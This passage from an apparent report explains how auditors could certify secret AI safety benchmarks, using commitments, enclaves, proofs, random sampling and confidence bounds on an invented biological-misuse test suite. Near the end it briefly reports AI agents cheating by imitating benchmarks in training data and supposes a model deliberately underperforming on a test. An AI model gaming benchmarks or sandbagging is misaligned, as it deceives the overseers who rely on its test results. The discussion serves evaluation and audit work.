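Rajore and colleagues applied the idea to private benchmarking in 2024. It suits an independent evaluator because, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't require anyone to hold both the questions and the weights. But the simplest versions assume both sides follow the instructions, and they don't stop the company from supplying an unusually cautious model. The company would also need to commit to its weights and prove it had used them.

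### Which statements can a company prove?

A company can prove any statement about its test that a computer can check from the committed data. For example, it can prove that no two items are identical. It takes the fingerprints of the items without their salts (which would make even identical items look different), treats them as numbers *a*₁ to *a*₄₀₀, and secretly sorts them into a list *b*₁ to *b*₄₀₀. It then proves that each number in the sorted list is larger than the one before, and that for a random number *t*:

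(*t* − *a*₁)(*t* − *a*₂)…(*t* − *a*₄₀₀) = (*t* − *b*₁)(*t* − *b*₂)…(*t* − *b*₄₀₀)

If the lists contained different numbers, the two sides would almost certainly differ. Wang uses the same check to prove that a model sorted some of its internal values correctly. The proof guarantees very little variety, because two items count as different even if they differ by only one comma.

| Statement about the test | Can the company prove it? |
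|---|---|
| It has exactly 400 items | Yes |
| No two items are identical | Yes |
| The score includes every committed item, and the total is correct | Yes |
| No item appears word for word in a certain training file | Yes, but not that the company trained on nothing else |
| No item is a rewording of another | Only according to a particular program, which may be wrong |
| At least 100 items concern failed laboratory procedures | Only if people trust whoever labelled the items |
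| The answer key is right | Only if people trust the experts who approved it, except where a computer can work out the answer |
| The questions are fair | No, though experts can sign a statement that they think so |
| The test covers the most important risks | No, for the same reason |

Human judgements can still be part of a proof. Two biologists could read the 400 items, label each one and sign the labels digitally. The company could then prove that both biologists had labelled at least 100 items as requests about failed procedures, without revealing the items. Readers would have to trust the biologists' knowledge and independence, but not the company's count.

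A proof can also make a bad scorer harder to find. If the invented company kept its faulty scorer secret, it could still prove that the scorer marked 8 of 400 responses as harmful. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

### Proofs or enclaves?

The same limit applies to enclaves. Bicakci (2026) proposes using them to show which model and scoring rubric a funding agency used on each grant application, but stresses that this doesn't make the judgement fair or scientifically correct (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*). The choice between the methods therefore depends on secrecy, trust and cost.

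| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs both secrets in readable form? | Only the software in the enclave | Whoever makes the proof | Nobody |
| What could allow a false score? | A flaw in the chip, or a leak of the manufacturer's keys | A flaw in the mathematics or the checking software | A participant who cheats, unless the method includes checks |
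| Extra computing cost | A few per cent in ordinary use | Roughly 40 to 95 times in the best current systems | Large, mainly because of communication |

Song objects that enclaves work only on certain hardware. A cryptographic proof avoids this limit and doesn't require trust in a chip's manufacturer, and anyone can check it years later. But people still have to trust the software. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their method is sound and hides the weights. They tested the code that carries out the method but didn't prove it correct, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

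In April 2026, Bicakci considered proofs too expensive for models with tens of billions of weights. Seven months later, Solberg proved a run of such a model for a few cents. An overhead of 50 or 90 times is still far too high for proving every reply to customers, but it matters less for a 400-item test that a company runs only occasionally. Long agent tasks are harder to prove. Solberg's longest runs had only 16,384 tokens, and a proof about the model can't show that a website or software tool gave the agent a genuine reply.

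An independent evaluator could combine the two methods. It would publish a root for its 400 questions, run them in an enclave, and commit to the replies. It would then reveal 20 random questions and their replies, keeping the other 380 questions secret, and ask the company to prove that its committed model gives the same replies. This would work only if the enclave ran the whole-number version of the model. If a faulty enclave had changed a tenth of the replies, the 20 proofs would expose at least one change about 88% of the time.

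## How could an auditor certify the quality of a benchmark that stays secret?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists certification schemes as something independent testers can build from safety research. Nobody appears to have published a scheme that certifies the quality of a whole secret benchmark rather than a score on it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In its scheme, the owner commits to every item, and an auditor picks some at random and tests each one. If all 100 sampled items pass, the auditor can declare at least 95% of the benchmark good, because a benchmark with more than 5% bad items would pass less than 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

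Rajore and colleagues don't specify what the test should be. The test applies to one item at a time, so it can't reveal a gap in coverage. For example, all 300 of the invented company's blunt requests might pass.

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, in which reviewers also rate each set of questions. But reviewers can see one another's ratings and gain standing by agreeing with the consensus, so one who notices a fault that the others missed may lose standing. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) covers proofs about a model's behaviour on audit data, not whether the data makes a good test.

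An auditor could still assemble a certificate from existing parts. The procedure would start with a public design and end with a signed statement. Nobody has yet tried the whole procedure.

### Sealing the suite and drawing a sample

The company starts by publishing its definition of biological misuse, the kinds of request the suite covers, the scorer's instructions and a rule for deciding whether an item is faulty. For example, an item might be faulty if its wording is ambiguous, its category label is wrong, or a full answer wouldn't help an attacker. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) supports publishing the procedures while keeping the items secret. It uses a mathematical model in which exposing items makes a benchmark less useful, while publishing procedures keeps its owner accountable. The model assumes these effects and doesn't measure them.

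The original suite would fail at this point, because any biologist who read the design would ask about the two missing kinds of request. Suppose the company replaces it with 400 new items: 100 blunt requests, 100 requests for specialist facts, 100 about failed procedures, and 100 that spread a dangerous request over several innocent-looking questions. It then commits to every item, every label, the scorer, and the test settings.

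The auditor could choose which items to inspect, but outsiders would have to trust that the auditor and the company hadn't agreed on them beforehand. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, called NoCherry. The company signs its list of fingerprints and registers it with several independent servers. A separate network of organisations publishes a new random number every three seconds, and a number generated after the company registers its list determines which items it must reveal. The servers sign receipts that anyone can use to recalculate the selection.

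NoCherry prevents backdating as long as at least one of the required servers is honest about when the company registered. The servers never have access to the items. In this case, the company would show the 60 selected items only to biologists with permission to read dangerous material, who would check them against the fingerprints. Any item the company refused to show would count as faulty.

A company could also register the same suite many times, with the items in a different order each time, and keep the version whose random sample has the fewest faulty items. If 20 of the 400 items are faulty, one random sample of 60 has a 3.6% chance of missing them all, but with 20 samples there is about a 52% chance that at least one misses them all. Under NoCherry, each server therefore accepts only one list under a given name. The auditor fixes the name in advance and afterwards checks with the servers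 what the company registered, so the company can't discard an unfavourable sample without the auditor noticing. It could still try again under another name, unless the auditor ties registrations to the company's real identity.

### What 60 clean items show

Suppose the biologists find no faults in the 60 items. For a very large suite, setting the chance of a clean sample of *m* items, (1 − *f*)ᵐ, to 5% gives the upper limit on the faulty share *f* at 95% confidence:

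*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

The limit is 4.9% for 60 items and 11.3% for 25. A quick approximation is 3/*m*, which gives 5% and 12%.

The limit is slightly lower for a small suite, because each item the biologists check leaves fewer unchecked. If *k* of *n* items are faulty, the exact chance of a clean sample is a product of *k* fractions:

(*n* − *m*)/*n* × (*n* − *m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × …

With 19 faulty items out of 400, this probability is 340/400 × 339/399 × … × 322/382, or about 4.2%. Since that is below 5%, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the suite has at most 18 faulty items.

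| Items in the suite | Items checked, none faulty | Limit for a very large suite | Limit for this suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 11.3% | 43 items (10.8%) |
| 400 | 60 | 4.9% | 18 items (4.5%) |
| 400 | 100 | 3.0% | 10 items (2.5%) |
| 200 | 25 | 11.3% | 21 items (10.5%) |
| 200 | 47 | 6.2% | 10 items (5.0%) |

If one of the 60 sampled items is faulty, the upper limit on faulty items in the company's suite rises from 18 to 28, or 7% of the suite. Correcting that item doesn't bring the limit back down, because its fault is evidence about the 340 items that nobody read. The company would have to look for similar faults throughout the suite, then commit again and have a new sample drawn.

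Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on how people will use the score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that about 5% of GSM8K questions were invalid, and that correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in one ranking. A suite with that many faults could still show that a model gives harmful help on half of all requests, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between models that score 2% and 4%.

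The calculation also assumes that the biologists recognise every fault they read. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,457 known software bugs, gives some reason to doubt this. An AI agent reviewed all the entries, and the benchmark's developers reviewed 100 of them without seeing the agent's verdicts. Of those 100, the agent rejected 17 and the developers rejected 12, but they both rejected only six of the same entries. Agreement was so poor (a kappa of 0.29) that the developers kept the whole set.

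If the biologists notice only half of the faults in the items they read, the suite could contain as many as 37 faulty items, or about 9%, even when they find no faults in a sample of 60. Two biologists should therefore read each item without seeing each other's verdicts, and the certificate should state how often they disagreed. The auditor could also mix a few deliberately faulty items in with the real ones to measure how many the biologists catch.

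### Twenty-five examples at Anthropic

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published an unusually clear account of how they decided which benchmarks to trust. The Anthropic study tested whether AI agents could devise training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and it measured success with existing benchmarks. Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand, and applied four criteria:

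- The labels on the inspected examples had to be accurate.
- The benchmark had to differ from the others for the same failure in its subject, source, scorer or format.
- The responses had to show the behaviour itself, and not a model that had misunderstood the task.
- The test had to run in about 30 minutes, if necessary on a representative subset.

The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. If the 25 examples were a random sample and all their labels were right, up to 21 of the 200 labels could still be wrong. A benchmark with ten wrong labels would pass this inspection about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues don't say how they chose the 25, and if they read the first ones in the file, the calculation doesn't apply.

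This matters less for their study than it would for a certificate. They compared each model with itself before and after training, so a wrong label affected both scores. They also read responses, which inspecting only the items would omit. But a company that wanted to release a model because it gave harmful help on only 2% of requests would need better evidence. Reading 47 examples instead of 25 would have lowered the limit for a 200-item benchmark to 5%.

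### Reference models and category counts

The biologists review the sampled items individually. To see how the whole suite behaves, the auditor runs it on perhaps 50 public models. An enclave suits this step because it keeps the other 340 items hidden from the auditor and prevents the company from inventing the results. The enclave can also check the fingerprint to confirm that it is running the suite the biologists sampled. Rajore and colleagues point out that an owner could otherwise show the auditor a good dataset and use a poor one for the evaluation.

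They also measured running time and data exchanged. On the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each sample took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary GPU and 0.054 in an enclave. Secure multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds and required the two sides to exchange about 39 gigabytes. At those rates, 400 items would take 21 seconds in the enclave, while secure multi-party computation would take about 82 minutes and 15 terabytes of messages. An audit could also include other companies' private models, because in the design by Trask and colleagues the enclave sends out only aggregate results and then shuts down.

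The auditor can compute two kinds of statistics from the results. The first is the suite's correlation with other tests, which is evidence about convergent validity. The suite should rank models much as another test of biological misuse does, and less like a test of refusing to write insults. The second is a set of statistics for each item. Truong, Tu and colleagues flagged questions whose results correlated weakly or negatively with results on the rest of the benchmark. Experts read the flagged questions from nine benchmarks and found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. However, no single statistic flagged every invalid question in GSM8K.

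The method assumes that one ability accounts for a model's results, which is doubtful for a misuse suite. A model can give a harmless reply because it refuses or because it doesn't know the biology. On a difficult request, a weak model that tries to help may do no harm, while a more capable model that also tries to help gives an attacker what they need. The method can therefore flag sound items. The biologists should read the flagged items as well as the 60 random ones, but only the random ones can support the 4.5% limit.

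The auditor also needs to check the scorer. A model that gives harmful help on 2% of requests would produce only about one harmful reply to 60 items, so the auditor needs a model that helps more often, such as one with its safety training removed. But such a model would seldom begin a reply with a warning, and the company's original scorer failed on harmful replies that began with one. The auditor should therefore give the scorer each harmful reply twice, once as written and once with a warning added at the start. If the scorer catches all 60 randomly chosen replies in both versions, its miss rate is below 5% for each version at 95% confidence.

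Finally, the certificate states how many items belong to each category. *Laminator* (2024) describes how an enclave can sign a dataset's fingerprint together with a summary of its contents, such as the ratio of men to women. The same method could certify that 100 of the company's items are labelled "failed procedure", but not that the labels are correct. The biologists' sample helps limit how many labels could be wrong, because wrong labels count as faults. If at most 18 items in the suite are faulty, at least 82 of the 100 are sound items about failed procedures. By the same limit, every item in a category of 15 could be faulty, so the biologists should read all the items in any small category that matters.

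### A specimen certificate

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and anything the auditor had to leave out. A certificate for the revised suite might read as follows (the results are invented).

| | |
|---|---|
| **Subject** | Biological misuse suite, version 2: 400 items, scorer and test settings, with the registered fingerprint |
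| **Intended use** | Measuring how often a chat model gives harmful help with known biological weapons, in English text. A low score does not by itself justify release. |
| **Items** | Two biologists found no faults in a random 60. At most 18 of the 400 items (4.5%) are faulty, at 95% confidence, if the biologists recognise every fault. They initially disagreed about three items. |
| **Scorer** | It caught 60 of 60 harmful replies, with and without an added warning. It misses fewer than 5% of each kind, at 95% confidence. |
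| **Coverage** | 100 items in each of four published categories. Three outside specialists reviewed the list and cannot rule out omissions. |
| **Comparison** | Across 50 public models, rank correlation of 0.6 with another misuse test and 0.2 with a test of refusing insults |
| **Not examined** | Other tests that the company may have run; whether a determined attacker could get more from the model |
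| **Assurance** | Level 1 of 4: the auditor relied largely on material from the company |
| **Expiry** | After six months, or sooner if any item leaks or the company changes the items, scorer or settings |
| **Signed** | The auditor, with a statement of who paid for the work |

The certificate gives three limits at 95% confidence, one for the items and two for the scorer. Each could be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the auditor can promise only that all three will be right in at least 85% of audits. A regulator who needed 95% confidence in all three together would have to ask for larger samples.

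The expiry terms follow Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a certificate should list its assumptions and lapse when an important one changes. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit of an AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit of one suite might cost less, though biologists qualified to do the work are scarce.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) identifies five ways an audit of a benchmark's validity can go wrong unnoticed, all from a single case study. The researchers introduced one of the faults themselves while repairing the audit. They ask auditors to publish a chronology of the problems they found in their own work, because readers may otherwise be unable to tell a clean result from a broken procedure. The auditor of the misuse suite could attach such a chronology to the certificate without revealing any items.

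### Choosing the suite by its results

A company could test its model on ten suites and submit only the one with the lowest score. An auditor couldn't detect this by checking the items, because all ten suites might deserve a certificate. If the model's true rate of harmful help were 4% on every suite, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 2.5% by chance.

With the early registration suggested in the section on cryptographic proofs, a suite on which an old model scored well by luck would give the new model little advantage. A suite that is easier for every model would still favor the new one, but the reference models' scores should reveal this, since they would all be higher than on comparable tests.

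Withheld tests are harder to deal with. The company may have another suite on which the model gave harmful help with a fifth of requests, and never mention it. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't show whether anything is missing from the committed set. They compare this with election audits, in which correctly counting a sample of ballots doesn't prove that every ballot is there, so officials check that separately.

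Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could check for omissions by sampling the company's logs, comparing internal documents with public ones, and accounting for how the company used its computing power. Suppose the logs record 500 evaluations, and the company left five of them off the list it gave the auditor. If the auditor checks 60 random log entries against the list, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 47%. Checking 200 entries would raise it to about 92%.

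None of this works if the company ran the test outside its normal logging system. Accounting for computing power might expose a large secret training run, but 400 short replies use too little to notice. An auditor can draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses to hand over records, as financial auditors do, but only if the auditor knows to ask for them. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on the people who wrote or ran the test to come forward. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels and rewards for such whistleblowers. If everyone involved stays silent, the auditor has no reliable way to discover the test.

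### Weak tests and suites written to pass

A company can also use a good suite badly. It might try each request once, cut replies short or leave on a filter that an attacker could easily bypass. Because the company committed to its test settings along with the items, the certificate can prevent some of this by fixing the number of attempts, the length of replies and the safeguards in place. An auditor could then repeat part of the test with more effort. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should test safeguards under strong attack and make sure their methods can bring out a model's true capabilities.

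An auditor who repeats the test with more effort can show that the company's attempt was too weak, but can't show that their own was strong enough, because an attacker may later find a better method or the model may have deliberately done badly on the test. The certificate should therefore describe the methods used and make no claim about what the model could do with other methods.

A company can learn from the published criteria what it needs to pass. Suppose it writes only 20 requests about failed procedures and rewords each one four times to fill the category. Every item might be sound on its own. But a random sample of 60 items from the whole suite would contain, on average, about four pairs that are versions of the same request, so the biologists would probably notice if they compared the items with one another. A company that disguised its rewordings better might fool them, though items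 that nearly always get the same result as each other from the reference models would deserve another look.

The company could also train its model on the kinds of request in the suite and leave it vulnerable to other kinds. Chen and colleagues saw something similar with AI agents that knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples used in the evaluation. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and one of the main kinds was building training data to imitate a benchmark. They also found that gains from improving a model's score on just one benchmark didn't carry over to other tests.

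An auditor could therefore write 100 extra items that the company never sees, and run them on the model in an enclave. If the model gave harmful help on 2% of the certified suite and 12% of the auditor's items, the gap would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be luck. If it gave harmful help on only 5% of the auditor's items, luck could explain the gap. The auditor's items would also have to be about as difficult as the company's, and results from the reference models could help to establish whether they are.

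### What published statistics give away

Publishing statistics could help other developers or would-be attackers work out some of the company's secret items. A grid showing how each of the 50 public models did on each item would be especially risky. Someone who had guessed an item could check the guess by giving it to the same models and looking for a matching pattern of results. Adding random salts to the fingerprints doesn't prevent this, because the guesser doesn't need the fingerprints. The company should give the grid only to the auditor and publish averages for each category.

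Even averages can leak information when they change. Suppose the company replaces one of the 100 items in a category, and a public model's rate of harmful help in that category rises from 12% to 13%. If nothing else has changed, anyone can tell that the model resisted the old item and helped with the new one. With figures for 50 models, they could work out how some of those models responded to the new item. The company can make this much harder by replacing 20 or more items at once and rounding the published figures.

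Repeated audits also make the suite less secret. Each new certificate requires the biologists to read a new random sample of 60 items, so after five audits they would have read about 56% of an unchanged suite (1 − 0.85⁵). Karamuk and colleagues point to research on reusable hold-outs as a way to estimate how many rounds a private benchmark can withstand. The company can slow the loss of secrecy by asking the same biologists back each time, but then no new reviewers check the suite.
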